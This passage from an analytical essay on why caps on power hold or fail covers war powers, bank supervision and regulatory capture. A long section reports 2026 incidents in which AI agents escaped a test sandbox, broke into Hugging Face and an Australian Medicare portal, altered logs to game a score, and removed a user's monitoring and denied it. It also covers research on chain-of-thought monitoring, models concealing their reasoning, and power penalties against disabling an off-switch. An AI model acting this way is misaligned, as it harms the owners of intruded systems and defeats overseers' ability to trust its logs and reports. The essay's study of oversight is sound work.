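| Strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, June 22, 2025 | Not reached; the strikes took one night | The strikes were limited and lawful | The Senate rejected a resolution, 47 to 53 |
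| Strikes on boats that officials said carried drugs, from September 2, 2025 | November 3, 2025 | These are not hostilities | The Senate rejected a resolution in October, 48 to 51 |
| Raid to capture Venezuela's president, January 3, 2026 | Not reached; the raid took hours | A law enforcement operation, already over | The vice president broke a tie to kill a resolution |
| War with Iran, from February 28, 2026 | May 1, 2026 | A ceasefire stops the clock, and hostilities then ended | Both chambers passed a resolution in June, which Trump ignored |

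A Justice Department lawyer, Elliot Gaiser, told members of Congress that the boat strikes fell outside the War Powers Resolution because they put no American troops in serious danger. Drones launched from distant ships carried out most of the attacks, and the strikes continued after November 3. Gaiser's argument extends Koh's and resembles regulatory arbitrage, because a president can avoid the clock by killing from a safe distance. The resolution's stated purpose is to ensure that Congress and the president decide together on entering hostilities, which doesn't depend on who is in danger. Gaiser could reply that Congress wrote it after tens of thousands of Americans had died in Vietnam and that its main concern was protecting troops.

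None of these operations was secret for long. Trump announced the first boat strike himself and posted a video of it. Officials withheld some important facts, such as the evidence against the people on the boats, but Congress had enough information to vote on every operation.

### The ceasefire argument

Trump reported the war with Iran on March 2, two days after it began, so the 60-day limit ran out on May 1. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on April 7, 36 days into that period. *Trump is supposed to get Congress' approval* (Rimmer, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators on April 30 that "the 60-day clock pauses or stops" during a ceasefire. The White House then told Congress that the hostilities had "terminated", according to Common Dreams' *'It Needs to End. Now'* (2026).

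Hegseth's version would leave 24 days if the fighting resumed. The White House's version is looser, because new fighting would count as a new conflict with its own 60 days. Under it, a president could bomb a country for 59 days, stop for a week and start again. It would be odd to require authorization for a war that really had ended on day 36, but on May 1 thousands of American troops were still in the region and the ceasefire was fragile. By July 23 the war had escalated, according to Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). Even if a new clock had started only that day, it would have run out on September 21 unless the fighting had stopped again.

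Some lawmakers said that Trump could simply take the 30 extra days, though the law allows them only for a safe withdrawal. David Janovsky of the Project on Government Oversight told CBS News that the extension was not "a 30-day blank check" (*As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices*).

### What Congress could do

The resolution also allows both chambers to order a withdrawal at any time by concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president for signature. They did so for the first time on June 23, according to CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026). Trump ignored it, according to Murray's *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*.

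He had a serious legal argument, based on the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in INS v. Chadha that Congress cannot bind the executive branch by a vote without sending the measure to the president to sign or veto. Administrations of both parties have said that this ruling also invalidates concurrent resolutions on war. Supporters of the 1973 War Powers Resolution reply that Chadha concerned a power that Congress had given the executive by statute, whereas the Constitution gives the power to declare war to Congress. Courts have not settled the question.

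Since Chadha, Congress has also been able to use a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Trump vetoed two in his first term, over Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all vote, so in practice Congress needs two thirds to stop a war, although the law originally required a majority to continue one.

Opponents of the war also had trouble keeping a simple majority. The day after the June vote, Trump confronted Republican senators at a lunch, and some of them then changed their votes on a separate measure, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. The Senate rejected another resolution by 49 to 50 in September and one by 48 to 51 after the November elections, in which Republicans lost both chambers. Thom Tillis, who had supported the September measure, opposed the last one because it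 would not go to the president and so was "just a statement from Congress". Trump influences many of the members who would have to restrain him, because he can support their opponents in Republican primaries.

The executive also argues more broadly that because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, Congress may not set a date on which he must abandon troops in battle. An enemy that knows the deadline also knows how long it has to hold out. Presidents have used force many times without a declaration of war, and their lawyers treat that record and Congress's acceptance of it as evidence of what the Constitution allows. The argument is stronger for a short raid than for a war lasting months. The Justice Department itself concluded in 1980, under Jimmy Carter, that Congress may generally impose the 60-day limit.

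Judges have mostly refused to decide war powers disputes. They dismissed lawsuits by members of Congress over Kosovo and Libya for lack of standing. In 1990, before the Gulf War, Judge Harold Greene rejected the claim that the president alone decides what counts as a war, but he declined to decide the case until a majority of Congress had taken a position. The June 2026 resolution arguably met that condition, though a court might still say that members who want to stop a war should use Congress's power over spending.

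The administration has asked for $67 billion in extra funding for the Iran conflict, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Congress can refuse by doing nothing, which restores some of the intended effect of the 60-day limit. Democrats, who take control in January, are considering using the funding bills to limit the war, but the military can draw on its regular budget in the meantime. A law barring the use of that budget for the war would again need the president's signature or two thirds of both chambers. Democrats might get Trump's signature by attaching the ban to a spending bill he could not risk vetoing.

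## AI agents that exceeded their limits in 2026 and who noticed

In the surveillance and war cases, the government held most of the records of its own conduct. AI developers are in a similar position with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by running commands and using other tools. The developer decides which systems an agent may use and logs what the agent does. But when an agent breaks into someone else's computer, the owner of that computer has logs too.

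In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing exceeded their limits many times. The records of four breaches are detailed enough to show when most of the steps happened.

| Breach | When it happened | Who noticed first | When OpenAI knew | When others heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | From May 12 | An OpenAI team | Late May | The public, in full, on August 26 |
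| An agent breaks into an Australian government health portal | June 19, Australian time | OpenAI, in a later search of its records | By August 12 | The agency on September 10, the public on September 24 |
| Agents take control of a server inside OpenAI | June 26 | OpenAI's security monitoring | June 27, and the full extent on July 5 | The server software's maker on July 6, the public in full on August 26 |
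| Agents break into the company Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face | July 20 | Hugging Face on July 20, the public on July 21 |

### The Hugging Face breach

In early July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and it ran the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages anyway, and that about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where companies and researchers share AI models and data. Many of them had tasks with no solution. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose was probably to learn how the test calculated its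 scores.

OpenAI had three warnings before the break-in, according to its technical report, published August 26. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using a message board. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after a server failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and fixed the flaws they knew about, and the tests resumed on July 7. The managers handling that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. By July 8, the agents were back on the internet.

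OpenAI had therefore detected the problem three times, and the weak stage was deciding what to do. If responders had paused the test on June 27 until they understood the message board, they would have acted two weeks before the break-in. Detection failed later, when OpenAI's next alert came on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

Hugging Face had found the intruders by then. It announced the breach on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but didn't know which company's model was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on July 20, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its records.

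Neither company alone could easily have traced the attack to its source. Hugging Face knew about the break-in but not who was responsible, while OpenAI had the agents' logs but didn't know what the agents had done to Hugging Face. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The July 19 alert was internal, but Hugging Face had announced the breach three days earlier.

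Hugging Face also had trouble investigating. It used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions in hours rather than days. But the safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to a model it could run on its own computers. A smaller company might not have had that option.

### The Australian Medicare portal

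In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved internal files. Nobody outside OpenAI noticed the breach. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on November 23.

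The government took the portal offline on September 15, 88 days after the breach. OpenAI documented the breach after 54 days and told the agency that runs Medicare 29 days later. The agency then took five days to confirm the flaw and shut the portal. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it during those 88 days. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) counts 84 days from the breach to OpenAI's notice, one more than the figures here, because it was still June 18 in California when the agent got in.

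OpenAI emailed its notice of the breach to an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours. They first rated the breach as low impact, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's delay but said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

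OpenAI's account also changed. In its September 10 email, the company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. On September 28 it apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which, as quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. The statement also described activity on three other Australian government sites, some of which involved only public data. An honest investigator may well revise early findings, but the agency had only the earlier version for 18 days.

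OpenAI reported this breach even though nobody else had noticed it, which Kaplow and Shavell's model would not predict. It found the breach in a review of old records that it began after the Hugging Face attack. By then governments and journalists were watching the company closely, so staying silent had become riskier. Without Hugging Face's discovery, OpenAI might never have searched its records from June.

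### Breaches that nobody noticed

On September 17, OpenAI disclosed six more cases, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini (2026), *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The Medicare breach was not among them, although OpenAI had documented it more than a month earlier. In October the company disclosed four more, including two that it rated critical but had not discovered or disclosed until months later (Forlini (2026), *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The state has not yet proved this in court, and it may count as several incidents what OpenAI counts as one.

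The best figures covering more than one company come from Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reported that Manifold had listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from the first act to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12 percent gave the exact model and version.

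The 70-day median is probably too low. Manifold's list ran to October 30, so it could include an incident that began on September 1 only if someone disclosed it within 59 days. Incidents from the same month that take 200 days to come out are missing. The list also omits breaches that nobody notices or that a company finds and keeps to itself, so neither the 59 nor the 80 measures how often agents exceed their limits.

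OpenAI's review, like the scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's former clients, exposed breaches that might otherwise have stayed hidden. It covered billions of runs, but OpenAI had tuned the search to the kinds of behavior it had seen in the Hugging Face attack, so it might have missed an agent that misbehaved in a new way. OpenAI ran the search itself, on its own records, and no outsider can say how many breaches it missed.

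### What OpenAI changed

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI argued that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Many of OpenAI's models write out their reasoning before they act, and the company uses other AI models to read that reasoning and flag signs of trouble. It already monitored much of its training and most of its staff's use of coding agents this way, but not the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

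That claim is hypothetical, and OpenAI made it after using knowledge of this attack to improve the system. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and responders had let the agents continue after the June 27 alert.

OpenAI has changed its rules on both points. It now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, use tools. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is now the default in those cases, whereas staff previously needed a reason to stop a test. The limit on Wells Fargo's size also stayed in place by default. The pause rule doesn't cover lesser alerts, and OpenAI has not said whether the June 27 alert would have counted as severe.

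OpenAI also paused some training of its newest models, and in November it signed agreements with four outside evaluators. METR will examine the monitoring of OpenAI's largest training run, and Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. The evaluators will see some of the same models, code and monitoring systems as OpenAI's researchers.

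METR's investigation in the summer shows the value and limits of such access. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI gave them more data when they asked for it. But the company chose the dates they could investigate, supplied the transcripts, and could remove nonpublic information from their report. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that it had tried not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. METR was more independent than the auditors whom factories in Gujarat chose and paid, but like them it could investigate only with the company's cooperation.

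### Whether a model's own account is reliable

Agents can affect even a company's own logs. METR found that agents had made small alterations to about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. They were trying to distort the result of a check that they wrongly expected to count toward their score. The alterations METR found didn't hide the attack, but it may have missed others.

OpenAI found that its models also tried to tamper with logs and outputs, and that they described these attempts openly in their written reasoning. This is good evidence that reading the reasoning can expose conduct that an agent's other records don't show. But researchers have found that models often leave the real reason for an answer out of their written reasoning.

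In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, another AI developer, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25 percent of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the hint came with a statement that the information had been obtained without authorization, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse.

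A model can use a hint on a multiple-choice question with almost no reasoning, but an agent can hardly plan a break-in over several days without writing some of it down. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models on harder tasks that require this kind of written reasoning. The models could hide their intentions from a monitor only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. Monitoring an agent's reasoning is therefore likely to catch complicated breaches more reliably than simple ones, such as reading a file that the agent should have left alone.

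Training can make the reasoning less informative. In another 2025 experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to watch for cheating by a second model that was learning to write code. The monitor caught 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the second model's reasoning and 60 percent when it saw only the actions. When the researchers lowered the second model's score each time the monitor flagged its reasoning, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it there. Other penalties based on what a model writes about itself could have the same effect.

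Developers can also ask a model to report its own breaches after a task. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described training a version of GPT-5 to add a confession after each answer, a separate account of whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and an admission did not lower the score for the answer. In tests meant to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4 percent of cases on average.

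The model broke its instructions and concealed it in 4.4 percent of all cases, so the share of breaches it concealed depends on how often it broke its instructions. If it broke them in 20 percent of cases, it concealed 22 percent of its breaches, but if it broke them in only 5 percent, it concealed 88 percent. The researchers could also check independently whether the model had misbehaved, which a company that relied on confessions to find breaches could not do. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the researchers had set the penalty for confessing at zero. A developer that retrained a model every time it confessed would raise that penalty, and the model might learn to confess less.

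Confession training does not determine how models behave in ordinary use. In one case of such use, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra removed monitoring from a user's code and denied it when the user asked, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti AI disattivano i controlli*. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, described the case publicly, but a single case does not show how often this happens.

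## Why some caps held and others did not

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents after the June 27 alert without asking permission, while Congress in practice needed two thirds of each chamber to stop the war with Iran. Both caps failed even though somebody had noticed a problem. The table compares the cases on the enforcer's ability to act and four other points. It lists surveillance and war separately because outsiders can watch a war but not a database search.

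| Case | Does a second party hold a record? | Does the capped party measure, or choose or pay the measurer? | Can the enforcer act alone and quickly? | Does the sanction outweigh the gain? | Can the capped party influence the enforcer? | Did the cap hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign contributions | Donors do, but nobody collects their records | Yes | No | Rarely | Yes | Unclear for direct gifts; large sums went around it |
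| Bank capital models | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Not for trading risk | Through lobbying | No |
| Conduits before 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by changing the rule | No breach to punish | Possibly | Only on paper |
| Wells Fargo | Only in fragments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little sign of it | Yes |
| Monopoly | Of contracts, not motives | Mostly | No | Often not | Possibly | Break-ups did better than conduct rules |
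| Pollution in Gujarat | Only after the backchecks began | Yes, until the reform | Yes | Only for the dirtiest plants | Little sign of it | Better after the reform |
| Corporate fraud | Some employees do | Yes | Partly | Often not for managers | Little sign of it | About two frauds in three stay hidden |
| Surveillance | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| War | Yes | Yes, but the fighting is public | No | No | Yes | No |
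| AI agents | Sometimes | No, but agents altered some logs | Yes | Unclear | Through the logs | No |

Many of these answers are matters of judgment. For example, Wells Fargo's exchanges with its supervisors are confidential, so it may have had more influence over them than outsiders know.

### Cases that do not fit

The Danish tax results suggest that a cap holds when someone other than the capped party keeps a record. But Wells Fargo complied for seven years without such a record, probably because many insiders could have exposed a false figure and because the bank needed the Fed's approval to grow again.

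The conduits don't fit either, since regulators knew how they worked. They could have changed the capital rule without anyone else's vote, but until they did, they had no breach to punish.

The limits on war and on Wells Fargo's size both stay in force without a new vote, but only the Wells Fargo limit held. The bank wanted something only the Fed could give it, while the president already had the troops and a regular military budget.

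The table also doesn't distinguish enforcers that can't act, like Congress, from those that can but don't, like OpenAI. Economists who study business regulation have mostly looked at the second kind, and they usually suspect regulatory capture.

### Stigler's theory of regulation

Economists often trace the idea of regulatory capture to Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although he never used that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. He argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry". An industry might want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on substitute products or help in fixing prices. Most voters lose too little from any one of these favors to fight it.

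One of Stigler's tests compared caps on truck weight across American states. By the early 1930s every state had such a limit, which officials could justify as protecting the roads. States allowed heavier four-wheel trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so lost less business to trucks. States with better highways also allowed heavier trucks. Together the three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

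We would expect the highway result even if legislators cared only about the roads, so the evidence for Stigler's theory comes from the other two factors. The rail-haul result could also have an innocent explanation, because long hauls may be typical of large, thinly populated states, where heavy trucks bother fewer people. An innocent explanation is harder to find for Texas and Louisiana, which limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railroad stations and 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one.

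According to a critique in ProMarket, Stigler "overclaims" when he presents regulation that benefits the industry as the general rule. He treated rules that hurt an industry as exceptions, and firms seldom ask for caps on themselves. His theory applies better to caps that hurt some firms more than others, such as the German capital rules that favored the largest banks.

### When a fine is worth fighting

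Glaeser and Shleifer (2003), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, considered offenders who oppose a rule only when it threatens them. A firm that faces a fine can hire better lawyers, delay the case, attack an official's reputation or give money to the official's political opponents. Suppose that enough of this pressure to make the enforcer give up costs the firm X. In the 2001 working-paper version, the economists show that a fine F works only if

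g ÷ p ≤ F ≤ X

where g is again the gain from a breach and p the probability of detection. The lower limit is Becker's condition. If the fine is above X, a firm that is caught will spend X to escape it.

Suppose a breach is worth $10 million, inspectors catch half of all offenders, and defeating the enforcer costs $50 million. Any fine from $20 million to $50 million will deter the breach. If the authorities then take Becker's reasoning to its conclusion, they cut inspections until they catch only one offender in ten and raise the fine to $100 million. The expected fine still equals the $10 million gain, but a firm that is caught will spend $50 million on defeating the enforcer instead of paying. Its expected cost is therefore $5 million, which is too low to deter the breach.

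Raising the fine to $100 million while still catching half of offenders would not have this effect, because a firm would expect to lose $25 million by breaking the rule. But any firm that broke the rule anyway would spend its money on lawyers and politicians, and the public would collect nothing. A very large fine therefore does the most harm when authorities use it as a substitute for detection.

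The cost of subverting the enforcer limits penalties just as a judgment-proof offender's assets do, but it protects the powerful rather than the poor. This limit matters more as a firm grows, because a larger firm gains more from a breach while an official may be no harder to intimidate. If the firm in the example were three times as large, the breach would be worth $30 million and the fine would have to be at least $60 million. Defeating the enforcer costs only $50 million, so no fine would work. Catching nine offenders in ten would lower the minimum fine to about $33 million. Officials could also make the enforcer harder to pressure, or make the firm smaller. Glaeser and Shleifer see the American campaign against business trusts in the early 20th century partly as an attempt to make firms too small to corrupt the courts.

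The condition assumes that a firm waits until it is caught before spending the $50 million. But in the working paper, the two economists also assume that a firm must build up its influence in advance, which changes the result. A firm would not spend $50 million in advance to protect a single breach worth $10 million, however large the fine, but it might if the same influence would protect six such breaches. Advance spending is probably closer to how caps on power work, since a capped party can keep its friends in office for years.

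The two economists' main evidence is historical. Between 1887 and 1917, American legislators moved much of the control of business from courts to regulatory agencies. Large companies had bribed judges and intimidated witnesses. The families of workers killed in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and about 40 percent received nothing, according to research they cite. This fits the model, but courts also refused compensation when the worker or a colleague had been careless, so corruption was not the only reason for the low payments. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* argues instead that firms can subvert regulators as well as courts, and that neither is better in general.

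The model also implies that a cap can be worse than no cap if the enforcer is very weak. In 1992 Russia created a commission to control monopolies, but it was too weak to control the large enterprises. Instead it listed small firms such as bakeries, whose owners often paid bribes to be removed. A weak state can still make some rules work. In the 1990s Poland set up an independent commission with strict rules for its stock market, which grew quickly. The Czech Republic relied on its courts, and fraud ruined its market.

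Enforcers may also keep fines low without pressure from the offender. *Profitable Misconduct* (2026) suggests that they may worry that large fines on companies would hurt innocent people, such as employees.

### Two examiners for the same bank

An enforcer's leniency is hard to measure, because a regulator that records few violations may oversee well-behaved firms. Bank examinations in the United States come close to solving this problem. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns at many state-chartered banks, usually switching every 12 or 18 months. Both rate banks on the same scale, from 1 (soundest) to 5 (weakest). Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings each bank received from the two kinds of examiner between 1996 and 2010. Because the calendar determined whose turn it was, differences in the banks' health can't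 easily explain differences in the ratings.

Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades, and 69 percent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, often partly reversing federal downgrades. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital while a federal examiner was in charge. A strict examiner therefore seems to have improved both the banks' self-reports and the decisions that followed from them.

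The leniency may have done harm. A bank was more likely to get into serious trouble later if federal examiners had rated it much more harshly than state examiners had. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap was associated with a likelihood about 40 percent higher. This part of the study does not rely on random or scheduled assignment, and the published version (2014) says only that inconsistent supervision "may" make regulation less effective.

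State examiners were most lenient when the local economy was weak. An increase of one standard deviation in a state's unemployment rate widened the gap between state and federal ratings by about half. States that spent more on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. Measures of political corruption in a state did not predict leniency. States where more examiners went on to jobs in finance were stricter.

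An early 2012 draft said that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states, but the 2013 version reported no support for corruption as an explanation. Capture could still play a part, since the gap was about 30 percent wider for a bank one standard deviation larger than average, and larger banks pay higher fees to state regulators. But larger banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so the size result can't settle the question.

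A state examiner who spares a struggling bank to protect local jobs isn't corrupt, and a ban on taking jobs at banks wouldn't change that decision. But the bank still escapes correction when correction matters most. The study covers only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination, and the typical bank had assets of around $100 million, so the findings may not apply to a bank the size of Wells Fargo.

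### Lobbying and the revolving door

The evidence for regulatory capture is stronger for banks that lobby. Lambert's *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (2019) found that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to take severe action against them. If ten in 100 comparable banks that did not lobby would face such an action, only five or six in 100 lobbying banks would. Each additional year of lobbying experience lowered the probability by 11.4 percent, according to Lambert's summary for the Cato Institute.

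Lambert found that lobbying banks later had a default risk about 12 percent higher than other banks and a return on assets almost 50 percent lower. If they had lobbied for an honest reason, such as showing officials that their loans were safer than they looked, regulators would have been right to leave them alone, and the banks should have done at least as well as others. Lambert concluded that capture fits the results better, though he couldn't rule out that some lobbying gave regulators useful information. Banks may also start to lobby because they are in trouble, but that would make enforcement against them more common, so it can't explain why lobbying banks faced less of it.

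The revolving door, in which regulators leave for jobs in the industry they supervised, is a more doubtful cause of leniency. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used résumés from a networking website to study the careers of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators. They found that more regulators left when enforcement was intense, whereas more should leave when it is lax if regulators earn their future jobs by going easy on banks. They suggest that banks value people who know the rules, and value them most when regulators enforce those rules strictly.

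This is evidence against regulators simply trading leniency for jobs, but it compares states and periods, not individuals, so it doesn't show that the strictest examiners got the best offers. Banks under pressure might also hire former regulators for their contacts rather than their knowledge. And regulators who expect to sell their expertise may prefer complicated rules, which would suit the largest banks.

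Studies of individual officials differ on whether the prospect of a private job makes them more lenient. In a 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, Ed deHaan and colleagues found that this prospect was mostly associated with tougher enforcement. In 2018 Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. A patent examiner can do a favor for a particular firm, while a lawyer who wins a difficult case impresses law firms that might defend clients against the agency. The risk of leniency may therefore depend on whether officials make decisions about their future employers.

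Restricting such moves might also discourage the most educated people from becoming regulators. According to Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, 88 percent of people who started in bank regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64 percent of those who started in 2008, and the most educated tended to leave soonest. Deterring them could weaken oversight, because the comparison of state and federal examiners suggests that poorly trained examiners are too lenient.

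### Which stage failed

If caps fail mainly because breaches go unseen or unpunished, the main obstacle in most cases should be poor detection or a lack of will or authority to act. The claim is wrong if the rule itself was usually at fault.

Poor detection was the main problem in Gujarat, where an experiment changed the measurement but not the penalties. It was probably also the main problem with corporate fraud, the banks' models and surveillance, though the evidence in each of these cases is weaker.

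In other cases, people knew about the breach and nobody stopped it. This happened with the war with Iran and with OpenAI's tests, although OpenAI's detection also failed later. It also happened with Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors knew about the danger but held back. Bank supervisors probably often know about such dangers, since examiners' ratings strongly predict which American banks will fail within a year. In antitrust, the main problem was often that courts and committees were slow, though Live Nation's alleged retaliation was also hard to detect.

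Even an honest and energetic enforcer would have done little about the conduits, or about most of the large sums that reached candidates' supporters through super PACs, because the problem was the rule itself. The rules also failed when the limits on coordinated party spending were repealed. The Federal Election Commission's lack of a quorum is a separate problem because it leaves the commission without the authority to act. The effect of this on direct gifts is still unknown.

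By this rough count, detection was the main constraint in four of the ten rows, the will or authority to act in three, and the rule itself in two. The remaining cap, on Wells Fargo, held. The claim that caps depend on detection and enforcement is therefore still sound, but these are two problems with different remedies. More inspectors would have helped the surveillance court but not Silicon Valley Bank's cautious supervisors.

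Someone else could reasonably classify several rows differently. The banks' models could count as a failure of the rule, because regulators chose to let banks measure their own risk, and the Basel Committee later responded with a floor rather than more examiners. Counting both that row and the surveillance row as failures of the rule would give the three explanations almost equal totals.

### What nine cases cannot show

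The cases show that a cap can hold without an independent record, as Wells Fargo's did, and can fail when everyone has the information, as happened with the conduits. They can disprove a general claim, but they can't show how often either outcome happens. Most of them are well known because something went wrong and somebody investigated. Caps that everyone obeys and caps that people break without anyone noticing produce no scandal and few documents, so both the greatest successes and the worst failures of detection are probably missing.

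Nine cases are also too few to separate five causes. Yes-or-no answers to the five questions in the table can combine in 32 ways, and several of the answers tend to go together. For instance, the presidents who influence the surveillance overseers also control the records, so it is impossible to tell from that case which advantage matters more. Nearly all the cases are American, and the two most directly about political power, those on war and campaign money, also have the weakest enforcers. This might be because powerful parties weaken their enforcers, as in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, or because the Constitution limits what Congress and the courts will do to presidents and to political speech.

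The evidence on bank examiners is clearer, though narrower, because the schedule changed one thing at a time. When the rotation began in the 1990s, banks went from having federal examiners every year to having them every other year. Compared with similar banks whose supervision had not changed, these banks saw their ratings improve, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less equity. No similar comparison exists for war powers or monopoly, where each case involves a different president, judge or company.

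## Penalizing an AI system's power when it influences the measurement

A developer could also build a cap into an AI system's own objective as a power penalty. Researchers have mostly studied such penalties in reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and receives a numerical reward computed by a reward function. This kind of cap needs no inspector or court, but something still has to measure the agent's power, and in two well-known proposals the agent measures its own.

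### The attainable-utility penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed penalizing changes in what an agent could achieve. The designer picks some extra goals, called auxiliary reward functions, that the agent does not pursue. For each goal i, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the total reward it could collect under that goal if it took action a in situation s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The penalty compares this with the estimate for doing nothing, written ∅:

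penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ scale(s)

where R is the reward for the task, λ is a weight that the designer sets, and the scale is the sum of the estimates for doing nothing.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and an agent that does nothing could earn 10 points under one and 20 under the other. Obtaining an administrator's password would change these figures to 16 and 18. The penalty is 6 + 2 = 8 and the scale is 10 + 20 = 30. With λ at 0.67, the default in the tests, obtaining the password lowers the agent's reward by 0.67 × 8/30, or about 0.18 points, so the agent comes out ahead only if the password adds more than that to the task reward.

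The penalty counts gains in power as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown.

The designer supplies R, λ and the auxiliary goals, but the agent learns every Q-value from its own experience. Similarly, German banks estimated the default probabilities used in their capital formula. Dividing by the scale also reduces the penalty for gaining power when the agent already has a lot of it. If doing nothing were worth 100 and 200 points instead of 10 and 20, the penalty for the same gain from the password would be only 0.018.

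Turner and his coauthors tested the penalty in five small simulated grid worlds. In one, the agent could reach its goal sooner by pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate would be stuck. In another, it could disable its own off-switch. Agents with the full penalty avoided the harmful side effect in all five worlds, even though the auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five goals were enough.

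A simpler version, which did not simulate the future, disabled the off-switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives the agent 1 point for each step it stays on, and each later step counts for 0.4 percent less than the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch one step later. The penalty is therefore 1. Both estimates are correct, but the formula compares disabling the switch with waiting one step, when it should compare it with continuing to do nothing, which would soon leave the agent off and earning nothing.

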